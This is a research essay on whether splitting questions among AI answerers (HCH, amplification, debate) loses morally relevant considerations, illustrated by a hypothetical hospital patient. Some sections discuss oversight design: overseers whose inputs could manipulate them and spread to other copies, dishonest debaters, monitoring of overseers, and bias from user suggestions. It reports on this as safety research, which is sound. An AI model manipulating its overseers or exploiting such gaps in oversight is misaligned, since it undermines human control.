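Language models often miss omissions even when they have everything they need to find them. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, a list of 15 words, a simple rule for choosing among them, and a proposed answer to check. When the researchers had deleted correct words from the answer, the model recovered them 64% of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the answers that were already complete. The gain was therefore about 9 points out of a possible 100, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was 30 points for wrong words that the researchers had inserted.

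In the same paper, models that reasoned at length before answering almost closed a related gap in compiling such lists from scratch. They could do this because a simple rule defined each list, and they could apply it to one word at a time. No comparable rule defines the considerations in a moral case.

Gaps are much easier to find when they are marked. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that had found almost every unrelated line inserted into a poem scored between 30 and 74 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers marked each place where they had removed something, performance rose by 35.7% on average. A decomposer can't mark a gap it hasn't detected, but a standard care form with a box for the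 patient's wishes would mark the gap in much the same way, because an answerer can see that the box is empty.

The test closest to answerer 1's situation used medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to compare notes with transcripts of the consultations they described. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below an intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 79% to 94% when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but 50% to 63% when they had removed one. Guessing would give 50%.

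A trace did not make the omissions easier to catch. The best of the eight designs scored 69% when the fact was missing from the note entirely and 53% when the note still stated it somewhere else. One likely reason is that a second mention makes a note look complete. The nurse's line is different, because it hints at a refusal that the assessment never states, but the result is still a reason not to assume that readers will notice a trace.

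The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method, which also let the model reason at length, flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. The best of the eight basic designs, which didn't let the model reason at length, flagged 8.3% and 6.5% respectively. But answerer 1 has no transcript to work from, so it would have to use general knowledge to list what the hospital should have considered.

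### Clues that appear only side by side

Splitting a case can destroy evidence that the whole file contains. Suppose Mr A's file includes a form recording that a nurse discussed the move with him and he raised no objection. It also includes a log showing that he spent an entire day at another hospital for tests. Each document gives a date, either Monday or Tuesday. If the conversation took place on the ward, the dates must differ. If a clerk made up the record without looking at the log, the dates will match half the time.

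| Date on the form | Date in the log | Conversation took place | Clerk made it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 50% | 25% |
| Tuesday | Monday | 50% | 25% |
| Monday | Monday | 0% | 25% |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | 0% | 25% |

An answerer with only the form sees Monday half the time and Tuesday half the time, whether or not the conversation took place. The same is true of an answerer with only the log. The total variation distance is 0 for each of them, so neither can detect anything. It is 50 points for someone with both documents, who can tell that the record is false when the dates match. Adding more answerers who each see one document would not help. The parent could compare the dates if both replies included them, but an answerer who has to summarise what Mr A agreed to has little reason to mention the day.

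Letting the answerers talk to one another may not be enough either. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 language models on 65 tasks in which agents had to pool what they knew. In one task, a group has to choose between three places of safety. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts together rule out the bridge. Across the tasks, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after several rounds of discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The groups tended to settle on a choice using the facts they all shared, without asking what other members might know.

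Groups of people had a milder version of the same problem. On three of the tasks, their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, but people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. Nobody had told the participants or the agents that their information differed. Answerers in a simple tree aren't told this either, and they can't talk to one another.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

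How much an answerer sees is a design choice, and readers of Christiano's work understood his intention very differently. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) distinguished two versions of the overseer, the person who answers questions and delegates subquestions in Christiano's scheme. A high-bandwidth overseer receives requests in ordinary language, has between 15 minutes and a day for each one, and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders estimated that this range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English.

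The limit is so tight because Christiano worries that some inputs could manipulate whoever reads them, and that one corrupted copy of the overseer might pass the attack on to others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, developers can try to verify that none of them has this effect.

A high-bandwidth answerer 1 could read the whole care assessment, wonder about the nurse's line and use all three ways of noticing an omission. A low-bandwidth answerer 1 would hardly have room for the question. "Would the home care for Mr A better than the ward does?" is 12 words long, and "Mr A asks every day when he can go home" is another 10. Together they are well above the range that Christiano thought probably safe. Low-bandwidth overseers can pass longer material to other copies without reading it, so one of them might still receive the nurse's line. But that copy would see only a few words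 of context, so it couldn't spot a mismatch between the line and the rest of the papers.

Saunders illustrated the restriction by pointing out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. Developers could record the person's response to every possible input. Anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. In Mr A's case, the input might be a few words about an old man asking to go home, and the table would need to return something like "Has anyone asked whether he agrees to move?" The table could hold general knowledge. For example, its entry for "moving an elderly patient" could mention consent and promises. But it could not hold the feeling a person sometimes gets from reading a whole file that something is wrong, before they can say what it is.

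This is close to Wei Dai's objection, which Saunders cites, that overseers who work in small pieces lose much of what people know. Christiano was more optimistic. In a game he had played, two debaters argued about what an image showed, defending "it's a cat" with a claim about its ears, then about lines and angles, and eventually about the colour of a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post replied that this works only for differences people can explain, and that most people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how. Another commenter guessed that explicit reasoning with a very large budget would beat intuition on enough problems to make the approach worth considering.

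Some knowledge in a moral case is easy to put into a few words, such as "He has refused to go." But a nurse's impression that a patient has agreed only to please his doctor may be as hard to explain as the difference between two faces. Saunders ended up more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work, because of the complications of low-bandwidth oversight.

### Isolation as a protection against bias

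*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) reports a different benefit of keeping answerers apart. It can make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the reasoning better reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. The researchers tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step before answering. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions while it could still see the original question. With factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

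| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last row is the best evidence for isolation. A user's wrong suggestion reduced accuracy much less when the model answered the subquestions without seeing it. The model did see the suggestion when it split the question, which may explain some of the remaining drop. Isolation made no clear difference to another bias, created by making "A" the correct answer to every example in the prompt.

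Isolating the answerers would help in the hospital case too. If answerer 1 knew that the hospital wanted the bed back, it might be inclined to favor the nursing home. But the same isolation keeps answerers 2 and 3 from learning that there is a man in the bed, which would have alerted them to an omission.

Faithful reasoning can also make an omission more harmful. A model that follows its subanswers closely is more likely to omit whatever they omit, while one that gives them little weight might answer the whole question directly and take into account that patients can refuse.

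Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. When no answer came back, it might repeat the subquestion without reliably fixing the wording. The parent could at least detect those failures. It can't in Mr A's case, because every subquestion has a good answer. The study covers one model that is now several generations old, so its numbers are a poor guide to how much isolation would help or hurt today.

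### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020, Ought published early evidence from an experiment with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought was either at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be true. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. In the simpler version, called depth 1, the case consisted of quotations from the review. At depth 2, it consisted of several subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

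Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

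When judges saw a claim without any evidence, they did no better than chance. At depth 2, they passed 11 claims, of which 10 were true. Precision, the share of passed claims that were true, was 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims that passed, was 0.42, and the judges assessed 69% of all claims correctly. At depth 1, precision was 0.82, recall was 0.36, and the judges assessed 65% of claims correctly. Ought reported no significant difference between the two depths.

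These figures overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The rule that gave 0.91 rejected a step if the most sceptical judges put its probability below about 23%. Under a rule that required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50%, precision fell to about 0.6 and accuracy to 0.59. The choice of rule mattered a great deal because judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

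Nine false claims passed under this second rule, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The reviewer was in fact glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation from the review could directly expose the gap.

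The judges of that step could have seen the gap, because they had the claim and all four subclaims in front of them. Another false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was much harder to catch. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but those clues were scattered across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. Ought said that such a claim might look more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. At most, a careful judge of this step could have pointed out that people also call adults brats.

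Both problems probably carry over to moral questions. The hospital's decomposer also has several true statements that seem to support a conclusion, and has to notice that something is missing. The answerers are worse off than Ought's judges, who had to check whether the evidence supported a claim and had a rebuttal to help them. Answerer 1 doesn't know that the hospital is deciding whether to move Mr A, and nobody has asked it to look for gaps.

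The scores are less relevant because people who have read everything about Mr A may still disagree about what to do, whereas an expert who had read the whole review could say with confidence whether a claim about it was true. Researchers could instead count how often a tree includes the considerations that most people who have read the whole case think matter. Even these readers differ in how reliably they recognise a moral consideration, so that standard would need testing too.

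Ought's rule for passing a claim would also have to change. One bad step is a good reason to reject a factual argument, but another patient's need for the bed might outweigh a sound objection to moving Mr A. The rule that worked best also relied on the most sceptical judges. That helps only if the judges differ from one another, as Ought's did, but the answerers in HCH are all copies of Hugh.

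## How well people and models notice moral considerations unprompted

In Mr A's care assessment, the nurse writes that he asks every day when he can go home. One reader can take this as a remark about his mood, while another sees a sign that he may not have agreed to the move. Researchers call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation moral sensitivity, and philosophers were writing about it decades before anyone tested it in a language model.

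### Seeing before reasoning

Barbara Herman (1985), in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, explains why Kant's ethics needs this ability. Kant's test is whether the principle behind an action could be a universal law, but a person has to describe the action before applying the test. If the hospital describes its plan as freeing a bed, the test turns up no objection, but if it describes the plan as moving a man who has refused to go, it has something to justify. Herman argues that people bring "rules of moral salience" to a situation. They learn these rules growing up, and use them to recognise that an act would injure somebody or break a promise. The rules don't settle what to do, but someone who lacks them doesn't see that there is a moral question.

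In *The Sovereignty of Good*, Iris Murdoch (1970) describes a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is common and noisy but always treats her well. Later the woman admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous. She looks again and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous rather than noisy, though she has learned no new facts and behaves the same as before. Murdoch thought that people can choose only among the options they see, so much of a moral choice is settled before they start to deliberate.

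In Lawrence Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), two seated subway passengers can both see a woman standing with heavy shopping bags. One notices that she is uncomfortable. The other sees only a woman standing, and so never weighs her discomfort at all. Blum argues that someone can accept the principle of helping people in discomfort and still not see that it applies.

Herman, Murdoch and Blum would all say that the hospital's verdict depended on what the decomposer noticed before it asked any questions. If Herman is right, much of what people need can be taught, and a decomposer could be given something close to a checklist that includes refusals and promises. Murdoch and Blum put more weight on patient attention to one particular person, which is hard to get from answerers who each have a few minutes and a few pages. Murdoch's example suggests that looking again can help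 without new evidence, but the woman in it knew her daughter-in-law well, while answerer 1 has only one document.

### Tidy cases and untidy ones

Most tests of moral ability in language models have not measured whether models notice moral considerations unprompted. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe how the writers of short test stories pick out the moral considerations for the reader. These writers keep the details that matter, leave out others such as the weather and the furniture, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end on an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume, as they do in conversation, that a writer mentions things for a reason.

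That last habit works against answerer 1. A question only about the quality of care implies that this is what matters, so the nurse's line looks like background.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much the tidying helped. In the first, members of the public and six models read 12 stories from published datasets. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named other information that would help. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new stories without the morally loaded language and with irrelevant detail added, and 586 people compared the answers.

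The researchers gave each model a score β, with the public's answers fixed at 0. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the public's is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Converting the published scores in this way gives the following figures for identifying relevant features.

| Model | Preferred to the public's answer, published stories | Preferred to the public's answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
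| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the group that ran the study, likens the pair of experiments to a natural experiment on the field's methods, but too much changed between them to isolate the effect of any one change. The stories, the moral vocabulary and the amount of irrelevant detail all differed, as did the judges, who lived mostly in North America the first time and in Britain the second. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. The gaps are also modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would win about two comparisons in five.

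Professional philosophers also responded to the new stories, and the judges did not rate their answers significantly higher than the public's on any measure. Either training in moral philosophy does little to improve moral sensitivity, or ordinary judges can't recognise the difference. Both possibilities matter if expert readers are to decide which considerations a tree should have found.

### Facts that shouldn't matter and facts that should

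*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to material that has nothing to do with the case. The researchers collected 30 short narratives and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, and put them in front of moral questions. In clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant narrative lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average.

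That number is the most alarming in this literature, but it comes from a very small model. Pleasant and neutral narratives also lowered the model's score, so much of the drop probably came from the extra text rather than its mood. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four models, showed no significant effect on two of the three datasets. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them worse.

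People may be no steadier than models. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute how much those experiments show.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed things that do matter, or at least matter to most people. One of their stories concerns a gang that has taken hostages, whom you can save only by killing its leader. The researchers might turn the hostages into your family, describe their suffering vividly, or spell out the good that breaking the rule would do. For each change v to a story x, they measured

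shift = P(break the rule | v(x)) − P(break the rule | x)

Across 302 stories and 22 models, most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the stories shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the story spelled out the benefits (8.3). Most models shifted most in response to the benefits.

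Only the shift for benefits bears on noticing, because the researchers meant to leave the outcomes unchanged. A reader who had already taken the benefits into account would have little reason to change their answer. So both people and models may have partly overlooked benefits they could have worked out, though emphasis can also sway a reader who has missed nothing. If they did overlook them, an explicit statement that Mr A refuses to go would have more effect than the nurse's line, even on a person or model that could infer the refusal from that line.

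Both studies recorded models' choices, so neither can show what a model noticed. A model that chooses to drive past the victim may still have noticed the injuries.

### Listing the same features twice

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) returned to asking for lists of features, on a much larger scale, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short stories that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover a wide range of moral concerns and social settings. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each story, first in a clean version and then with noise: an emotional narrative, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The idea is that a model with good moral sensitivity should find the same features with and without the noise, and researchers can check that without deciding which features are correct.

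An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured how similar two features were. If A is the clean list and B the noisy one, the score is the average, over the features in A, of each feature's closest match in B:

s(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ max_b cos(a, b)

In the reverse comparison, the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while answers to unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar. The measure can detect a collapse, since a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of answers to unrelated stories in several conditions.

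Comparing a model's answers to the clean and noisy versions of a story can't detect a consideration that the model misses both times. Suppose a file records the doctor's promise to Mr A, and a model overlooks it in both versions. That model scores as well as one that finds the promise twice. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme version of this problem, in which a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly stable. They relied on earlier research to establish that models do well on clean stories, and didn't check the lists of considerations that models gave for the clean stories in this study.

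Averaging also hides the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features in the clean version, including Mr A's refusal. In the noisy version it repeats nine word for word and drops the refusal, whose closest remaining match scores 0.6. The score is (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96, well above the average of any model in the study. The missing feature could still reverse the verdict, as the refusal did when it changed the value of the other considerations.

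### Why the results conflict

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, co-authored both the 2025 experiments and MORPH-1K, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he writes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may not discriminate well enough.

The results conflict partly because the models differed. The 30% shift came from a model with 3 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, whereas the MORPH-1K models were recent, mostly large and set to reason at length.

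The wording of the stories may matter more. The MORPH-1K researchers selected stories rich in moral vocabulary and told GPT-5.4 to leave the existing wording alone when it added irrelevant details. In the second experiment of 2025, the researchers removed the loaded words. It is easier to find the word "betrayed" in a long paragraph than to notice a betrayal that nobody has named. The nurse's line contains no moral word either, so the older experiment, which had more discouraging results, is closer to answerer 1's situation, even though its models are out of date.

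Results also depend on what researchers ask a model to produce. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. The researchers then scored the reasoning of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. On the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, the models averaged 52.7%, ranging from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for Qwen3-235B. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients, much as the hospital's decomposer failed to consider what Mr A wants.

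A score of 52.7% is better than it sounds, because nobody fits every consideration into a short essay. The benchmark's own experts wrote essays of about 500 words that were meant to be good, and these averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the overall measure, where a perfect answer scores 1. That measure also covers logic and advice, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Models that write more also meet more criteria, and in several families a smaller model beat the largest one.

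In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. They measured how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered on 100 of the dilemmas, and compared this with the scores for the models' essays.

| Model | Captured when writing a list | Scored when writing an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
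| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

So models can often name considerations that they leave out of an essay. This helps a decomposer, who could ask for a list of considerations before splitting the question. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, did about as well as the best ones, which is suspicious. Either the automated judge was too quick to count two criteria as making the same point, or anybody could guess most of the considerations from the type of case. A list of such considerations, like any general list of factors, would be more likely to include Mr A's refusal than the doctor's promise.

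The lists also had gaps. In the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most to add, Zhu and Lazar found an average of about two criteria per dilemma that an expert had included and a given model had not. The models included more than twice as many that the experts had not. Many of the models' additions were about reasoning well, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way, and a hospital could follow them and still not ask Mr A anything.

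### When nobody mentions morality

Asking for morally relevant features tells a model that there are some to find. Answerer 1 has only a question about care.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to that position by testing whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals while they do another job. In one condition, the instructions said that the researchers would score the agents on deliveries, teamwork and whether they conducted themselves as moral agents, without defining what that meant. The agents then treated the animals as morally relevant. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, reasoned that a moral agent wouldn't deliberately harm an animal. When the instructions didn't include the moral criterion, the agents left the animals out of their reasoning.

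The researchers couldn't tell whether the instruction reminded the agents that their actions had consequences or gave them a score to pursue. Either way, the models could apply the consideration but didn't do so unasked. It is uncertain how far this applies to Mr A's case, because people disagree about how much animals matter, while almost everyone thinks a patient's refusal has some moral weight.

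A model may evaluate conduct without being asked, and its answer to a question about care may not show it. Liga (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that change a model's answers to moral prompts. On 400 scenarios, removing these heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten at random took away 1% to 3%. The models relied on the same heads even when nothing in the prompt asked for a judgment. However, the heads serve every kind of norm that Liga tested, and the scenarios described the conduct openly, which is an easier test than a refusal the model has to infer from one line.

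### Fixed subquestions

Researchers have also tried splitting every moral judgment into the same subquestions. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, wanted to predict when people would accept breaking a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. Their method, MoralCoT, asked a model whether the action broke a rule, what the rule was for, and who would be better or worse off, and then asked whether the action was acceptable. MoralCoT predicted people's judgments better than the other models they tried, all of which are now very old. Prompts with an explicit moral structure have also improved the accuracy of a dozen later open models.

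A fixed list would help the hospital because it raises "Who would be worse off?" in every case, even when the decomposer is thinking only about beds, and anyone who answers that question in Mr A's case has to think about Mr A. But the list protects only against the kinds of omission its writers foresaw. None of its questions is about promises, so a promise would come up only if the rule in question was about keeping promises.

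MoralCoT also gave the model the whole story at every step, as did the tests of moral sensitivity other than HarvestBench, where agents acted in a simulated setting. A fixed question about who would be worse off is much less useful to answerer 3, who sees only two daily costs.

### An experiment with planted omissions

Lazar argues that anyone who has summarized a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. He suggests testing models on logs from real AI agents that are known to contain a morally relevant event. Splitting a case into parts removes still more detail, and researchers could measure the effect by leaving out details on purpose.

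The researchers would start with long case files and have several people read each one in full. A consideration would qualify if most of these readers named it independently. They would then write subquestions covering every qualifying consideration, and delete the ones about one consideration. The remaining subquestions would all still have good answers, as the hospital's did. For Mr A's refusal, answerer 1's slice could come in three versions.

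| Version | What is true of Mr A | Line in the care assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | He refuses to move | "Asks every day when he can go home" |
| Filler | He has agreed to move | "Asks every day when lunch is" |
| No trace | He refuses to move | Neither line |

The difference between the first two rows shows how often answerers pick up the trace. The third row shows how often they raise the patient's wishes from general knowledge alone. The researchers would not need to test a willing patient who also asks to go home, because his slice would be identical to the first one. They would still need to know how common such patients are to decide how much weight to give an objection.

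The instructions shouldn't hint that anything is missing, since that would turn the task into a search for gaps. Two more groups would help locate the problem. One would get the whole file with answerer 1's narrow question, and the other would get answerer 1's slice with the hospital's original question. If the first group also ignored the refusal, the narrow question would be the cause. If the second group noticed the trace that answerer 1 missed, the slice would have held enough evidence, and the narrow question would again be the cause.

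Grading would be simpler than in most tests of moral sensitivity. Kilov and colleagues say that having one model judge another's moral sensitivity is like having students mark each other's homework. In this test, the researchers know what they removed, so a grader only has to check whether the reply mentions it. Nurses and members of the public could answer the same subquestions under the same time limit.

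The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose 5% of answerers ask about the patient's wishes when they see the filler line and 15% do so when they see the trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 137

independent replies in each group. Repeated samples from one model on one case wouldn't count as independent, so they should come from many different cases. The cases should also include hints of different strengths, from a patient who asks to go home to one who has told a nurse that he won't leave. If answerers pass over even the plain refusal because nobody asked about it, the fault lies less in their ability to notice than in what they take their job to be.

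## Letting answerers challenge the question they are given

How answerers understand their job depends partly on which replies they are allowed to give. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Besides blaming one side, both or neither, a reader can reply INFO, for "Not Enough Info", if the story leaves out details that would settle the matter. Shaw and colleagues kept this option when they gave posts from the forum to language models. For another set of moral questions, their prompt allowed only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable", with no option for objecting to the question.

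### Four replies besides an answer

An answerer who has doubts about a question could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | What answerer 1 might write | What the parent then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for context | "Has Mr A agreed to the move?" | Find out, and send the question again |
| Name a missing consideration | "He asks every day when he can go home, so his wishes may matter here." | Decide whether to add a subquestion |
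| Reject the question | "Comparing the two places is premature until somebody has asked him." | Pose a different question |
| Answer under a stated assumption | "Somewhat better, if he is willing to live there." | Check the assumption |

"Questioning the question" refers to this family of moves, not to one defined protocol. The moves have different drawbacks. A request for context delays the work until somebody replies, and a mistaken rejection can waste time across the whole tree. An answer with an assumption attached lets work continue, but a parent in a hurry may read "somewhat better" and ignore the assumption.

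The following procedure is one way to combine the four.

```
reply(question, slice):
1  if the question has no answer, or the slice contradicts what it assumes:
2      return a rejection, with the reason
3  gaps = facts the slice leaves open that could change the answer
4  if there are gaps and the parent accepts questions:
5      return a request for those facts
6  answer = best answer, assuming the likeliest value for each gap
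7  missing = considerations the question leaves out, suggested by
             the slice or by general knowledge
8  return answer, the assumptions behind it, and missing
```

Answerer 1 gets past line 1, because the two places can be compared and nothing in the care assessment contradicts the question. At line 3 it should find a gap, because the comparison depends on whether Mr A is willing to live in the home, which the assessment doesn't record. If the decomposer accepts questions, answerer 1 asks whether he is willing and stops.

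Otherwise answerer 1 has to guess. In the invented figures used earlier, 8 of every 14 patients who ask to go home accept the move, so it assumes that Mr A does too. At line 7 it adds the nurse's remark and perhaps the possibility of a promise, from general knowledge. Its reply might be: "Somewhat better, assuming he is willing to live there. The assessment doesn't say whether he is, and he asks every day when he can go home. Has anyone promised him anything about his stay?"

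The procedure depends on what the answerer notices at lines 3 and 7. An answerer who sees nothing odd in the nurse's remark will reply "Yes, somewhat better", as before. Line 3 also needs a threshold, since almost any unknown fact could change an answer. The answerer can raise the promise only at line 7, because it doesn't affect which place would look after Mr A better.

### Asking for a procedure first

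A parent can also invite the challenge before splitting anything. Christiano and Saunders suggested a strategy of this kind for Ought's 2019 experiments with human participants. Until March 2019, the participants split up tasks to do them. They then switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

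In these experiments, a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and offered competing answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could lie about quotations. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between two answers to it.

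Under Christiano and Saunders's strategy, the judge always begins by asking the experts how to choose between the two answers, then follows the procedure they give. This makes sense for a judge who has seen too little of the review to know what to ask. If the hospital's decomposer did the same, somebody who had read Mr A's file might reply that the first step is to talk to him. But answerer 1 has not read the file, so its advice on procedure would be less useful than that of Ought's experts.

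The strategy also requires someone to judge the procedures. The dishonest expert can recommend one that favours the wrong answer, and a judge who applied the same strategy to two competing procedures would start by asking for a procedure for choosing between them. Ought's game could end only when some judge picked an answer without asking anything further.

Ought did not show that the method worked reliably. The staff had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the tactics participants found suited only album reviews or the rules of the game. The staff also struggled to devise good strategies, and concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem intensively. The staff's other ideas included splitting each answer into claims with supporting evidence, and asking the experts which parts of an answer were likely to mislead. They thought none of the strategies,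 including Christiano and Saunders's, was sufficient on its own.

The experiments also took a lot of work. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the tree never produced an answer at the root. Ought's remedy was to have the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. That would not help with Mr A, because the tree has no branch for a consideration that nobody asked about. Ought also planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. Voting can correct a careless answer, but all the voters would receive the same faulty question.

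### The overseer's manual

Saunders also proposed working out good questions in advance. He contrasted three ways of picturing the human in HCH. In the first, a crowdworker called Bob splits questions using his own good sense. In the second, a safety team led by Alice writes a lookup table of 100 million possible queries, with instructions for splitting each one. In the third, Alice's team writes a manual, tests how people like Bob apply it, and monitors Bob as he follows it. Saunders thought Bob's good intentions were not enough reason to trust a very large tree, but that the team's design work might keep it safe.

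A manual could tell every answerer to run the procedure above, or to ask about consent whenever a question concerns moving a patient. Wei Dai objected that this gives up part of what attracted people to amplification, the hope that a system built from human reasoning would cope with problems nobody had anticipated. A manual seems to require its designers to notice all the critical problems before they build anything.

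Saunders partly agreed. He replied that designers could increase safety by adding many entries, such as a thousand different checking questions to flag that something might be going wrong. Bob could also do things that a table can't, like noticing a typo in a question and answering it correctly anyway. But Saunders accepted that the designers would still need some process for correcting every way reasoning can fail.

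How much Wei Dai's objection matters depends on how specific the checks are. A specific check such as "Has the patient agreed?" works only because someone on Alice's team thought of it. A general one such as "Does this question take for granted something nobody has checked?" covers far more cases, but relies on Bob to notice the assumption. In Mr A's case, a few specific checks would help a lot. Any team writing a manual for hospitals would include a check for consent, and might well add one for promises after the first complaint about a broken promise.

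### Questions whose answers could reverse the judgment

Nobody can run a thousand checks on every subquestion, so answerers need a way to choose which ones to run. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a system that chose clarifying questions about moral situations, using models that are now very old. They reasoned that a clarifying question is most useful when different answers would lead to different judgments. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is kind if that person is a colleague but irresponsible if it is a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

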